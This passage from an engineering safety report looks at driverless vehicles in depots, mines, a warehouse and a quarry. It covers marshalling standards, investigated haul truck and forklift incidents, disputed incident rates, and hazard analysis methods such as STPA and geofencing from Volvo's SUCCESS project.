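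These deployments are good evidence that a building can steer vehicles reliably enough for daily work. They are weaker evidence of safety, because Pandey and colleagues rely on the suppliers' own web pages, and neither supplier appears to have published figures for collisions, emergency stops or distance driven. A car plant is also an easier setting than a parcel depot, because the cars are new and empty and most of the people nearby are trained staff. Delivery vans carry varying loads, have worn tyres and brakes, and are driven by many different people.

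Bus and truck depots offer less evidence. The projects in Bern and Austin had not reached regular driverless service, and no bus or truck depot appears to have published a safety record for such a service in 2025 or 2026. For now, a depot's safety case has to rely mainly on analysis, tests and experience from car plants.

### Standards for marshalling

*Automated Vehicle Marshalling* (Schiegg, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) treats depots, car plants, car parks and charging stations as settings for the same technology. Several organisations have written standards for it, each covering a different part. ISO 23374-1, published in 2023, covers valet parking, including system requirements for mixed and exclusive traffic. VDA worked from a 2021 version and added detailed messages and time limits.

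ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, extended the approach to depots in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Automated Vehicle Marshalling (AVM)* (2024), which defines the messages between building and vehicle. ETSI assumes that the radio link cannot meet every safety requirement, so the safety components at each end have to detect errors. Each message carries a counter to reveal repeated or missing messages and a checksum to reveal corrupted ones. Designers can use driving permissions that expire or a direct emergency-stop command. If they set a time limit for missing messages, exceeding it has the same effect as an emergency stop.

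The closest standard to the depot design is SAE J3292, *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026). Pandey and colleagues list it as work in progress, but the engineering society SAE International published it on 13 April 2026, the month after their analysis. It covers low-speed driverless movement on private, geofenced sites, including depots, with the building doing most of the sensing and planning. It specifies an architecture, performance requirements and the two messages that pass between building and vehicle.

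SAE explicitly leaves ASIL requirements out of the scope of J3292. A depot could therefore buy vans and sensors that comply with the standard and still have to decide for itself how reliable the brakes, speed limiter and emergency stop must be. Compliance would help vans from one maker work with a building system from another, but it would not determine any of the ratings in the depot analysis.

In *Impact of Network Latency on the Lateral Control in Automated Vehicle Marshalling*, Mejri, Münchhausen and Flormann (2026) point out that existing standards set requirements for network performance and message formats but not for core driving functions such as motion control. To study how network delays affect steering, they set up a test vehicle on Wi-Fi in an indoor car park and on an outdoor track.

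The problem grows with speed. VDA allows the car park to send a position measurement that is up to half a second old, and recommends that the car use its own motion sensors to estimate how far it has moved since. In half a second, a car travels 1.4 metres at 10 km/h, and a van at the depot's 15 mph would travel 3.4 metres. Without correcting for the delay, the van could start its turn into a narrow bay more than half its own length too late.

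## Three incidents in mines and a warehouse

The depot analysis lists what might go wrong with prototype vans. Mines have used driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, so regulators there have real accidents to investigate. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) reports 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia.

A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. In a driverless fleet, a central system assigns the routes, and each truck detects obstacles with its own sensors. Access to the area is controlled, but water carts, bulldozers and light vehicles with human drivers use the same roads.

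Two of the incidents below happened in Western Australia and one in Washington State. Investigators reported no fault in the driverless vehicle itself in any of them. Western Australia's mine safety regulator appears under three names because it was the Department of Mines and Petroleum in 2015, then the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), and is now WorkSafe WA.

### A junction that existed only in the software

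The state's Significant Incident Report 226, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, gives no date or place. Haight and Burgess-Limerick match it to an entry in the regulator's database for BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 August 2014. The sequence was as follows:

1. Mine staff released a turnaround loop for use in the control system, along with the junction that led to it. Nobody marked the junction on the ground or told drivers what it was for.
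2. During the night shift, the control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at the junction and drive round the loop, so that it would end up beneath an excavator's bucket.
3. A manned water cart was approaching from the opposite direction. Its driver did not know that the truck was about to turn.
4. The truck turned. The driver realised where it was going and tried to get out of the way, and the truck detected the cart, but they collided.
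5. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

WorkSafe Western Australia lists three direct causes: the two paths crossed, the junction was unmarked, and the truck was going too fast (about 40 km/h) to avoid the cart after detecting it. Two other causes contributed. The mine had inadequate procedures for managing changes to the roads in its control system, and the cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, although a screen in the cart showed it.

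A later incident in Canada gives a rough idea of how quickly such a truck can stop. In August 2025 a driverless haul truck travelling at about 46 km/h slid about 38 metres and came to rest in the opposite lane, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025). If it was travelling at 46 km/h when the slide began, its average deceleration was *v*²/2*d*, or 2.1 m/s². With the same deceleration and a half-second delay before braking, a truck at 40 km/h needs about 34 metres to stop. If it detected a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead, it would hit the obstacle at about 28 km/h. A truck travelling at 20 km/h would stop in 10 metres.

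The water cart was also moving. The truck would take almost 6 seconds to stop, and in that time a cart coming towards it at an assumed 30 km/h would cover another 47 metres. To avoid a collision, the two would have to be about 80 metres apart when the truck began to react.

Sensors with a longer range might not have helped, because until the truck turned, the cart was just a vehicle in the oncoming lane. The truck's own route created the conflict. The control system had that route and could have kept other driverless trucks away from it, but it could not stop a human driver from going there. A sign at the junction would at least have warned the driver that vehicles might turn.

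The screen in the cart was supposed to cover this gap, but other entries in the database show that such screens can fail to do so. In March 2016 a water cart driver saw a truck on the screen, judged that there was room to turn, and collided with it. In June 2019 another driver, with a light tower shining into the windscreen, misread a truck's location on the screen and stopped 3 metres from the truck. In a third case a driver looking at a screen between the front seats did not see the truck ahead, and the vehicles stopped about 4 metres apart.

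Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that the design of these displays deserves attention. Better placement would help, but a driver still has to look away from the road to read one. It is safer to prevent the control system from releasing a new junction until someone on the ground has confirmed that the signs are up.

### Two trucks that drove off as operators boarded

DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (Report 286) is dated 24 May 2021. The incident took place on 29 December 2019, according to the database entry that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote.

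1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the driverless trucks failed, and two of them stopped.
2. Staff believed that the two trucks had lost contact with the control system. In fact they were still in contact and had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost it. The control system had put a "safety bubble" around those vehicles, and the trucks were waiting outside it in what the system calls exception mode.
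3. Two operators went out to board the trucks and drive them away manually.
4. Someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area, in the belief that none of the driverless trucks could resume work by themselves.
5. As the operators reached the trucks, a colleague deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact, and its bubble disappeared. The trucks went back to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.
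6. One operator got into the cab, braked and switched to manual control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The bubble kept the trucks away from vehicles whose positions the control system could no longer confirm. Deactivating a vehicle removed it from the system's records while the vehicle and the people around it were still on the road. The trucks started to move because the data had changed, and the data did not include the two operators on foot.

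DMIRS names three direct causes. The operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not realise the trucks were in exception mode, and removing the bubble returned the trucks to autonomous mode. Contributory causes include poor understanding of what the trucks do in each mode, a network with little backup, and a system that let staff override a critical safety control. The operators also did not notice the lights that showed each truck's mode, and the trucks could not detect a person about to board. DMIRS adds that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger.

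The operators' mistake is understandable, because a truck that has lost contact and a truck waiting for a bubble to clear both stand still with their brakes on. Someone has to fetch the first, but the second may leave at any moment. The operators could tell which one they were approaching only from the mode lights or the control room, and the control room staff seem to have been mistaken too.

DMIRS asks mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, to make those states recognisable in the field, and to assess the risk wherever staff may override a safety control. It also suggests moving stranded trucks by remote driving, or by having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to climb aboard. Remote driving would probably have worked here, since both trucks still had a connection. It would not work for a truck that had really lost contact, so mines would still need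 a safe way to board.

### A strip of plastic under the forks

The third incident killed a worker at a water bottling plant in Washington State on 9 December 2015. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Program, 2018) describes it. The vehicle was a driverless forklift that navigated using lasers and reflectors, so it counts as an AGV here. When its sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle.

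1. A forklift stopped with its forks raised, and its alarm went off. Investigators believe that a strip of plastic torn from a pallet's wrapping was hanging in the area its sensors covered.
2. The warehouse's dock coordinator, who was 45 and had worked there for about a year, apparently reached under the forks to pull the strip out. He did not press the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling outside the area the sensors covered.
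3. With the strip gone, the forklift resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.
4. Another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the vehicle. It then began to move again, and the colleague ran over and pressed the emergency stop.
5. Emergency responders arrived within minutes, but the coordinator died of his injuries.

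Nobody saw the forks come down, so the investigators inferred the second and third steps, and the FACE Program labels its account preliminary. The inference fits the evidence well, because other employees said that strips of plastic often set off the alarms, and the forklifts resumed work as soon as an obstruction was gone unless someone had pressed the emergency stop. The forklift's second movement suggests that its sensors still did not register the injured man.

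The Australian regulator divides causes into direct and contributory ones, but the program does not. Under the regulator's scheme, the direct causes would be that the coordinator was under raised forks, that he had not pressed the emergency stop, and that the forklift resumed automatically. The frequent false alarms would be a contributory cause, because a worker who has to clear plastic several times a shift will eventually look for the quickest way to do it.

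The manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Someone would then have to reset the forklift by hand. The vehicle carried signs warning people not to stand under the forks, and state rules require employers to keep workers out from under the raised part of a forklift, loaded or not. The FACE Program recommends that employers put the manufacturer's requirements into their written procedures, train workers in them, provide refresher training, and do spot checks.

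These measures all rely on people remembering a rule every time. The Department of Mines and Petroleum asks mines to prefer measures that remove a hazard or change the equipment, because they work better than procedures. The designer could have made the forklift stay stopped after detecting any obstacle until someone reset it. That would have taken no more time than following the manual, and a worker in a hurry couldn't have skipped the reset. The plant could also have switched to wrapping that doesn't tear into strips, giving workers fewer reasons to approach the forklifts.

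### Held or shut down

The two trucks and the forklift were all standing still, and in each case a person took that to mean the machine was safe to approach. But the control software had only paused them, and each would carry out its unfinished command as soon as the obstruction cleared. At the mine a colleague removed the obstruction without knowing what this would trigger, and at the bottling plant the coordinator appears to have removed it himself.

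A safe state, as defined at the start, lasts until someone deliberately restarts the machine. A held machine is not in a safe state, even with its brakes on, because it can move again without a deliberate restart. The table separates the modes. DMIRS considers exception mode unsafe to approach. The conditions for restarting combine recommendations from DMIRS and the FACE Program with what went wrong in the incidents.

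| Mode | What the machine does | Who may approach | What a safe restart requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Carries out its current command | Nobody on foot | Does not apply |
| Held (exception mode, or an obstacle stop) | Stands still and resumes when the obstruction clears | Nobody, until someone has suspended it | A check that nobody is near the machine, as well as a clear path |
| Suspended (or emergency-stopped) | Stands still until a person resets it | Trained staff who have confirmed the mode at the machine and with the control room | Everyone accounted for, a reset by someone who can see the machine, a warning signal and a new command |

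A stopped machine can still be unsafe to work under. An emergency stop prevents the software from lowering a forklift's forks, but they may still drop if the hydraulics fail. The forks need to be lowered or propped up before a worker reaches under them.

The new command in the last row matters because conditions may have changed while the machine was standing still. A truck that has waited an hour shouldn't carry out an instruction that suited the earlier traffic. Under VDA's valet parking rules, a car abandons its trip when someone opens the door, and a haul truck could drop its command when someone opens the cab or touches the ladder.

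A collision in October 2018 shows that a manual restart can also go wrong. A driverless truck had stopped on a ramp in a Western Australian pit, and the system had created a single lane for others to pass it. A worker boarded the truck, restarted it and drove up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick explain that the restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, so the other truck could not allow for it. The cab gave the driver no indication of the delay. The start-up procedure could require the driver to wait until the control room confirms that the truck is visible to the others.

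### The same release at Christmas Creek and Goonyella

Two other incidents were similar, but no operator was trying to board. On 11 February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed into a parked one. According to a newspaper account quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the driverless truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection. When the connection returned, the driverless truck detected the parked one behind it with its lidar and stayed where it was, but then reversed anyway.

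Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the incident was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*. The company added that the truck had been moving slowly and that no people or manned vehicles were involved. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reply that there was clearly an error in the communication between the truck and the control room. Gaines may have meant that every part worked as designed. That would do little to support a safety case, because the parts together still drove a truck into an obstacle that its sensors had already detected.

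In August 2023, communications failed at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* (Australia's Mining Monthly) reports that the operator of a manned excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and got out. The connection came back while the operator was returning to the cab. A driverless truck that had been waiting in position began to reverse and hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom. Nobody was hurt. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said the equipment had no defects.

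| Place and date | What held the machine | What released it | Who was nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, Washington State, December 2015 | Plastic in the sensors' field | A worker removed the plastic | The worker, under the forks |
| Christmas Creek, February 2019 | Lost connection | The connection returned | Nobody, only a parked truck |
| Western Australian mine, December 2019 | Safety bubble around other vehicles | A colleague deactivated the last of them | Two operators about to board |
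| Goonyella, August 2023 | Lost connection | The connection returned | The excavator operator, on foot |

These incidents happened after the vehicles had stopped, whereas most discussion of lost contact, including the depot's 3-second limit, concerns how soon a vehicle stops. People use a stoppage to get out and do jobs they can't do while the machines are moving, so the moment contact returns may be the most dangerous part of an outage. After the Goonyella incident, the inspectorate told mines to review their start-up procedures following communication failures.

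Unions and regulators disagree about how strict the rules should be. Jason Hill, a safety representative of the Mining and Energy Union, told Australia's Mining Monthly that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, prefers rules that set out the risks to control and let the mine choose the method. Hill's rule would be hard to apply across a whole pit, where somebody is nearly always out of a vehicle. A narrower rule would bar any machine from restarting by itself after an outage until someone has confirmed that the area around it is clear. This rule would address all four cases in the table and be simple enough to prescribe.

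### Accidents without a broken part

Haight and Burgess-Limerick use Report 286 and the October 2018 collision to argue that the usual methods of risk analysis are insufficient. Those methods are meant to find parts that fail, but in both incidents the machines did what their designers intended, and the people lacked information about what the machines were doing.

The HARA for the depot shows the difficulty because it starts from malfunctions. One of its hazards is a van that accelerates without a command. In Report 286, by contrast, the trucks had a command, though an old one, and the function that resumed it worked.

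Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend adding methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst using STPA lists the commands that people and software give, and asks when each would be dangerous to give, to withhold, or to give too early or late. For example, "Resume" is dangerous whenever a person is within reach of the truck. The analyst would then ask how the software could detect this, and would find that it had no information about people on foot.

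This is a persuasive use of the method, though the dangerous command is easier to find after the accident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a comparison of two traditional and two newer techniques. Each technique identified some hazardous interactions between people and automation, and each had weaknesses. They take this as a reason to combine techniques.

### Rain at Jimblebar

The second truck collision of 2019 had a different cause. Two driverless trucks hit each other at about 11 p.m. on 16 March, at the mine where the water cart accident had happened, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. After heavy rain, an empty truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. DMIRS told the trade publication ATN that the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

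BHP had not imposed its wet-weather speed limits because the storm arrived suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring the mine to have adequate controls in place while the investigation continued. The regulator's director of mines safety, Andrew Chaplyn, said it was critical to verify local conditions, since operators run the trucks from control rooms on site and in Perth.

A driver who feels the wheels slip will slow down and may warn others by radio. A driverless truck depends on traction control and on someone setting a lower speed limit for the wet stretch. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found ten incidents in the state's database in which driverless trucks lost traction, often on roads that a water truck had just sprayed. In July 2017 one of these trucks was descending a ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slip. It braked to 9 km/h and stayed in its lane, then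 drifted off its programmed path, braked hard and slid into the earth bank at the roadside. The ramp had too much water on it, and the truck's data showed that it had worked as designed.

When a truck leaves its lane, the system's emergency response is to brake hard, which makes the truck slide further on a slippery road. A collision with another driverless truck injures nobody, but the truck could instead hit a light vehicle with people in it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also describe a driver who crossed a junction less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck in January 2018, did not stop and did not report it. They suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake. On a wet road, the truck might not have stopped in time.

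### Pascoe's evaluation of one mine

The most systematic study of such incidents is Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020). It was the first evaluation of its kind, and compared the recorded causes of safety incidents with the experiences of people who worked with the trucks. Pascoe and two supervisors published the incident data in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022). *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023) covers the face-to-face interviews with 25 employees.

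The incident data cover 998 events at a mine that opened in 2013 and gradually replaced manned trucks with driverless ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar. In financial years 2014 to 2018, manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks averaged 866. The most frequent hazard was driver awareness for manned trucks and the condition of the road, including objects on it, for driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks but did not remove them.

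The rates differ by about 11 per cent, which is too little to establish that driverless trucks had fewer incidents. Even if the 998 events were split equally between the two kinds of truck, which would give the most precise comparison, the driverless rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 21 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. That calculation treats the incidents as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

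According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who quote Pascoe's findings, loss of traction on wet roads caused 27 per cent of the driverless trucks' incidents. When trucks lost their network connection, they stopped at once and often left their lane. The sensors could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so trucks braked hard for harmless objects and sometimes slid.

Several incidents depended on people's actions. Drivers of light vehicles were supposed to close off an active work area in the control system, and when they forgot, trucks drove into it. Bulldozers that cleaned up around the excavators had the most incidents. The system could move a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other, so a truck could suddenly enter the work area of a bulldozer driver who wasn't watching the screen. In the water cart accident, too, a route changed in the software and a driver nearby did not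 know.

### Why the rates disagree

Published figures on the safety of driverless haul trucks differ widely. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the overall incident rate at Jimblebar fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. They attribute these figures to Pascoe and colleagues, as they do the averages of 968 and 866. Both averages are higher than the starting rate of 590, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same calculation. One set may be based on all hours worked at the mine and the other only on hours driven, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

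The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites the fall of more than 90 per cent as an example of the lower collision risk with driverless trucks. The fall is weak evidence of lower collision risk because the rate covers incidents of every kind. The mine was also new in 2013, and a new mine's incident rate would probably fall as its workers gained experience, with or without driverless trucks.

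Rio Tinto makes a more specific comparison, reporting 0.27 near misses involving trucks per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Most of the driverless sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that they may differ from the others in more than automation, though such differences probably don't explain the whole tenfold gap. BHP also says that Jimblebar has 75 per cent fewer collisions than its mines with manned trucks. Both figures come from companies that have invested heavily in the technology.

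Rio Tinto's 0.27 is also about 3,000 times lower than Pascoe's 866. The two figures must measure different things, so rates can be compared only within each study.

The regulator's incident reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because they don't include the hours worked or the number of incidents that mines kept in their own records. The database holds summaries, chosen to raise awareness in the industry, of 61 incidents with automated equipment from January 2010 to May 2021, 53 of them involving haul trucks. Jimblebar alone logged 998 truck incidents in five years, counting both manned and driverless trucks, so the public summaries are a small selection.

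The reporting rules also affect the selection of cases. According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum, mines had to report a truck that started to move without an all-clear, whereas a near miss with an oncoming vehicle was only potentially reportable. Nobody had to report a truck that failed to start. No public record shows how many times held trucks have resumed with nobody nearby, so the four cases in the table above can't be used to estimate a probability. They do show that the hazard has occurred at different companies with different machines.

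Automation may also make incidents more visible, which would make driverless trucks look worse than they are. The driver who crossed in front of a truck in January 2018 did not report it, and the mine found out from the truck's recordings. If a person had been driving the truck, the event might never have entered the statistics.

Even an accurate count of incidents would not show the main advantage of an empty cab, which is that no one is inside to be hurt. In January 2018 lightning struck a driverless truck, and a tyre exploded and damaged the cab. In May 2018 another driverless truck slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto its side. Each would count as one incident whether or not anyone was on board. But people still have to approach the trucks to recover, inspect and calibrate them. A useful rate for Report 286 would be the number of unexpected movements per thousand boardings, because the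 risk, like that of entering an AGV area, depends on how often people do it. No mine appears to have published this rate.

Mining companies do publish output. The driverless fleet of 78 trucks at the Roy Hill mine has moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Fortescue's fleet, then about 137 trucks in the region, had hauled more than a billion tonnes by September 2019, according to E&MJ's *Optimizing autonomous haulage*. These totals show that the technology is mature in production, but they can't show how safe it is without incident counts.

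### The code of practice and ISO 17757

Western Australia published its code of practice in 2015, the year after the water cart accident. One of the risks it lists is failing to convert a virtual junction into an actual one on the ground, which is what happened at Jimblebar. The Department of Mines and Petroleum also asks mines to record changes to a work area before switching it between manual and autonomous operation. Vehicles that change mode need a procedure for checking, clearing and acknowledging the transition.

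Most of the code is advisory, because a mine can meet its legal duties in other ways if the result is at least as safe. But courts may treat the code as evidence of what is known about a hazard, so since 2015 a mining company in the state would have found it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an unmarked junction.

The code is less clear about held machines. Its chapter on system design says the system should shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails. But the trucks in Report 286 could meet the code's looser definition of a safe state as long as nobody approached them. The code also says an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a manned one when communications fail. That was not the case for the two operators, because a manned truck whose radio has failed does not drive away while someone is climbing its ladder.

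After the Goonyella collision, Martin Ralph, the state's chief inspector of mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that WorkSafe was reviewing the code to reflect newer safety law and changes in technology. In February 2025, the published version was still the one from 2015.

The international counterpart is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which sets safety requirements for autonomous machines, their control systems and the infrastructure they use. ISO confirmed it as current in 2024. Many of its provisions can also apply to autonomous machines on other worksites, so it is relevant to ports and quarries. A Western Australian working group contributed to the first edition (2017).

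That edition has sections on the digital map of the terrain, entry to the area where the machines operate, visual indicators and audible alarms, changes of mode, and stop systems, including one that stops every machine at once. Together, these topics cover the unmarked junction and the boarding of held trucks. A mine may still apply the sections poorly, and the December 2019 incident happened more than two years after the first edition appeared.

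Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider the existing standards and guidelines incomplete because they do not adequately cover how people and automation work together. They recommend that mining companies borrow methods from defence, aviation and rail, where buyers test operators' understanding of a system before accepting it. A simple test for haul trucks would be to send trained operators to a stationary truck, ask them which mode it is in, and count the correct answers.

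## Volvo's Electric Site: testing a quarry in simulation

Haight and Burgess-Limerick want mining companies to look for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. From December 2018 to October 2020, a Swedish project called SUCCESS tried to do this for a quarry. Mälardalen University led it, with the machine maker Volvo Construction Equipment and the safety assessment firm Safety Integrity as partners. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, funded the project, and AAIP's *SUCCESS* (2020) reports the results.

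At Volvo's Electric Site quarry, an excavator feeds blasted rock into a mobile crusher, and battery-powered driverless haulers carry the crushed rock to a second crusher. Volvo's own research project used eight of these haulers. A hauler loads either under the first crusher's conveyor belt or from a wheel loader. People drive the excavator and the wheel loader. The loader's driver can use a screen in the cab to call a hauler, choose where it stops and send it away when it is full. A central server gives each hauler its missions and manages the traffic.

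### Safe machines on an unsafe site

Analysts who follow the safety standards for construction machinery assess one machine at a time. They assume that its operator will act in a critical situation, for example by pressing the emergency stop, so they may rate the hazard lower. A driverless hauler has no operator to do this. AAIP also argues that machines that are each acceptable on their own can still create a hazard together.

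In the main example, two haulers with working collision avoidance arrive at the same loading point. The second may still not have enough room to stop if it enters the loading zone at speed while the first is standing there. Analysing either machine alone would not reveal this problem.

Shared data can also turn a harmless fault into a dangerous one. Suppose the wheel loader's satellite positioning is off by 15 metres. The loader's driver steers by eye and may never notice, so the fault would seem minor in an analysis of the loader alone. But the server uses that position to direct the haulers, and one of them could drive to a spot where someone is working.

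### One command in four steps

The team applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend for mines, to the moment when a person takes over a hauler by remote control. Staff do this to start a hauler in the morning or to remove one for repair. The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. Here the losses were injury to people and damage to equipment. The hazards were a hauler coming too close to a person, entering a dangerous area, squeezing someone beside it, or being unable to slow down and stop.
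2. They draw a diagram of who sends which command to whom. The operator asks the server for a hauler, and the server grants or rejects the request. If it agrees, it also sends the hauler a command called "Approve Checkout", which tells the hauler to obey the remote control instead of the server.
3. They ask when each command would be dangerous, which includes applying it for too short or too long a time. Approve Checkout is dangerous if the server sends it when nobody has asked. The hauler would leave the server's control in the middle of its work with no remote control connected, and any of the four hazards could follow.
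4. They work out how this could happen. The team named a fault in the server's software and a transmission error.

The simplified example produced 15 dangerous commands of this kind. The designers can then write requirements to prevent them. For Approve Checkout, a sensible requirement would be that the hauler stops before control is handed over and stays stopped until the remote control has responded.

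The team rated a missing Approve Checkout command as not hazardous, because the hauler keeps working for the server. That judgement is debatable, because the server sends the operator a separate message that the request has been granted. If that message arrives but the command does not reach the hauler, the operator may walk up to a machine that is still under the server's control. The two operators who tried to board haul trucks in Western Australia made a similar mistake.

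### Two correct commands and a confused hauler

STPA examines one command at a time, so analysts can miss a dangerous combination of commands that are each correct. The team therefore added Petri nets, diagrams in which markers move between circles that represent states. One circle represented the server controlling the hauler, and another represented the remote control doing so. The team drew a net for each system, joined the nets and simulated the markers' movement.

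In one simulation the hauler ended up with markers in both states, and the net locked up. A real hauler can't be in both states at once, but the result pointed to a real problem. If an operator hands a hauler back to the server by mistake and immediately requests it again, the server sends a command to return to automatic mode, then a second command that contradicts it. If the messages are delayed, the hauler and the server can have conflicting information about who is in control. The team reproduced the fault by delaying the messages.

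The Petri net covered one hauler with two states. The team warns that nets for a whole site become very complex and that it is hard to show that a net represents the system correctly.

STPA also covers little that the diagram of commands leaves out, such as the distance between machines or a change of route. A quarry's layout can change daily, and after each change the analysts would have to revise the diagram and repeat the search. To address this, the team described the site at three levels before starting the analysis. The first covers the whole site, including visitors and rescue teams, the second covers the exchanges between machines and people, and the third covers each machine. The team believes this helped it find risks it might otherwise have overlooked, including the remote takeover.

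### Guide words and fault trees

To search more widely for hazards, the team used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the part-by-part method that CHASNZ suggested at Auckland. The analysts divided the quarry into eight systems and combined each function with guide words such as "late", "no", "more", "incorrect" and "reverse". For example, "late" applied to the wheel loader's position means that a hauler acts on an old position and may come too close. "Other than" applied to a mission means that the wrong hauler receives it. The study also covered hazards that the diagram of commands left out, such as a dirty camera lens, bad weather or a person in a camera's blind spot.

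Some of the study's proposed remedies don't fit the causes. For example, the study traces an incorrect mission to a wrong command from the loader's driver or the site manager, which the system fails to detect, but the remedy it proposes is an efficient networking protocol. A better network would still deliver the wrong mission, so a check on the mission itself would be more useful.

The team then built fault trees, which start with an accident, such as injury to a person, and work down through its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or an AND gate if several must occur together. In the published tree, a failure of the hauler's lidar can result from a fault in its mirror motor, position encoder, light emitter or light receiver.

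The gates in a fault tree show how much a second safeguard helps. Suppose a hauler receives a wrong mission once in 1,000 trips and its obstacle detection fails once in 100. If a collision needs both failures and they are independent, it happens about once in 100,000 trips. The published trees contain no probabilities, so they show how an accident could happen but not how likely it is. The team's view that communication failure is the most vulnerable point is therefore a judgement.

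### Four kinds of geofence

The team turned the results into safety requirements and implemented many of them as scripts in two simulators that Volvo uses to train drivers. A script at the end of each virtual path detects when a hauler arrives, reads its mission, waits until the hauler has loaded, unloaded or charged, and releases it onto the next path when there is room. People can drive a loader or an excavator in the same virtual quarry from a linked simulator.

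AAIP calls these simulators digital twins. By the stricter definitions given at the start, they are simulations, because they receive no data from a working quarry, whereas the twins used to supervise some container terminals do receive data from the working site. Even the "operational data" that the project used to test its monitoring came from the simulators.

Many of the requirements took the form of geofences, which the team divided into four kinds. The last column of the table below adds what each kind depends on.

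| Kind | When it applies | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Always, in a fixed place | Haulers may not enter a store of dangerous materials | A current map and an accurate position |
| Dynamic | As conditions change, and it can move | A capsule-shaped zone surrounds a hauler whose obstacle detection has failed | Prompt detection of the failure |
| Time-based | At set times | At the end of the day, haulers may drive only to the parking area | A schedule that matches what people are doing |
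| Conditional | Unless a stated condition is met | When something blocks the route, a hauler may take a new one only behind a human-driven vehicle | A driver who chooses a safe route |

The loading zone shows how a static geofence works. One hauler stands at the loading point, where its speed limit is zero. A second reaches a sensor at the entrance and sends the server a request to enter, and the server signals it to queue. When the first is full, the server sends it out and lets the second in at no more than 20 km/h.

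The entrance is closed unless the server opens it, so a hauler that has lost contact with the server must stop there. Unlike a car under VDA's valet parking rules, it may keep driving until it reaches the next closed zone. On the way, it relies on two zones around itself. It slows down or stops when an obstacle enters the outer zone, and the inner zone marks its emergency stopping distance.

Some safeguards could fail together. If a hauler's speed sensor breaks, the system calculates the hauler's speed from the distance it has covered on the map. That calculation and the geofences both depend on the hauler's measured position. The team added site cameras to help locate the haulers, which would reduce the problem where the cameras have a clear view.

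Geofences can also conflict. After a serious failure, such as a hauler losing its brakes, the server can close the area around it and send other haulers away, including those standing at the loading point. But the loading point's geofence sets their speed to zero. To settle such conflicts, the team ranked the geofences, with fixed zones first, then emergency and maintenance teams, then vehicles and other people. Under that ranking, a hauler at the loading point would stay there, in the path of the one that can't stop.

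Ordering a stationary machine to drive away is itself risky, because someone may be standing beside it, as at the Western Australian mine. The server would need confirmation that nobody was there before sending the order.

### Three runs in the simulator

The team demonstrated the simulated site in three runs, each with two haulers. Each hauler's mission was an ordered list of paths, chosen from the 19 in the model. In two runs, the team put a wrong path into one hauler's list, which is the kind of dangerous command that STPA is used to find.

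| Run | Fault injected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Both haulers completed their missions without a collision or deadlock |
| First fault | Hauler 2 was given a path from the other hauler's loading loop | It found an unplanned route and finished late, without a collision |
| Second fault | Instead of the unloading path, hauler 1 was given a track that hauler 2 was using | The haulers met head-on and collided |

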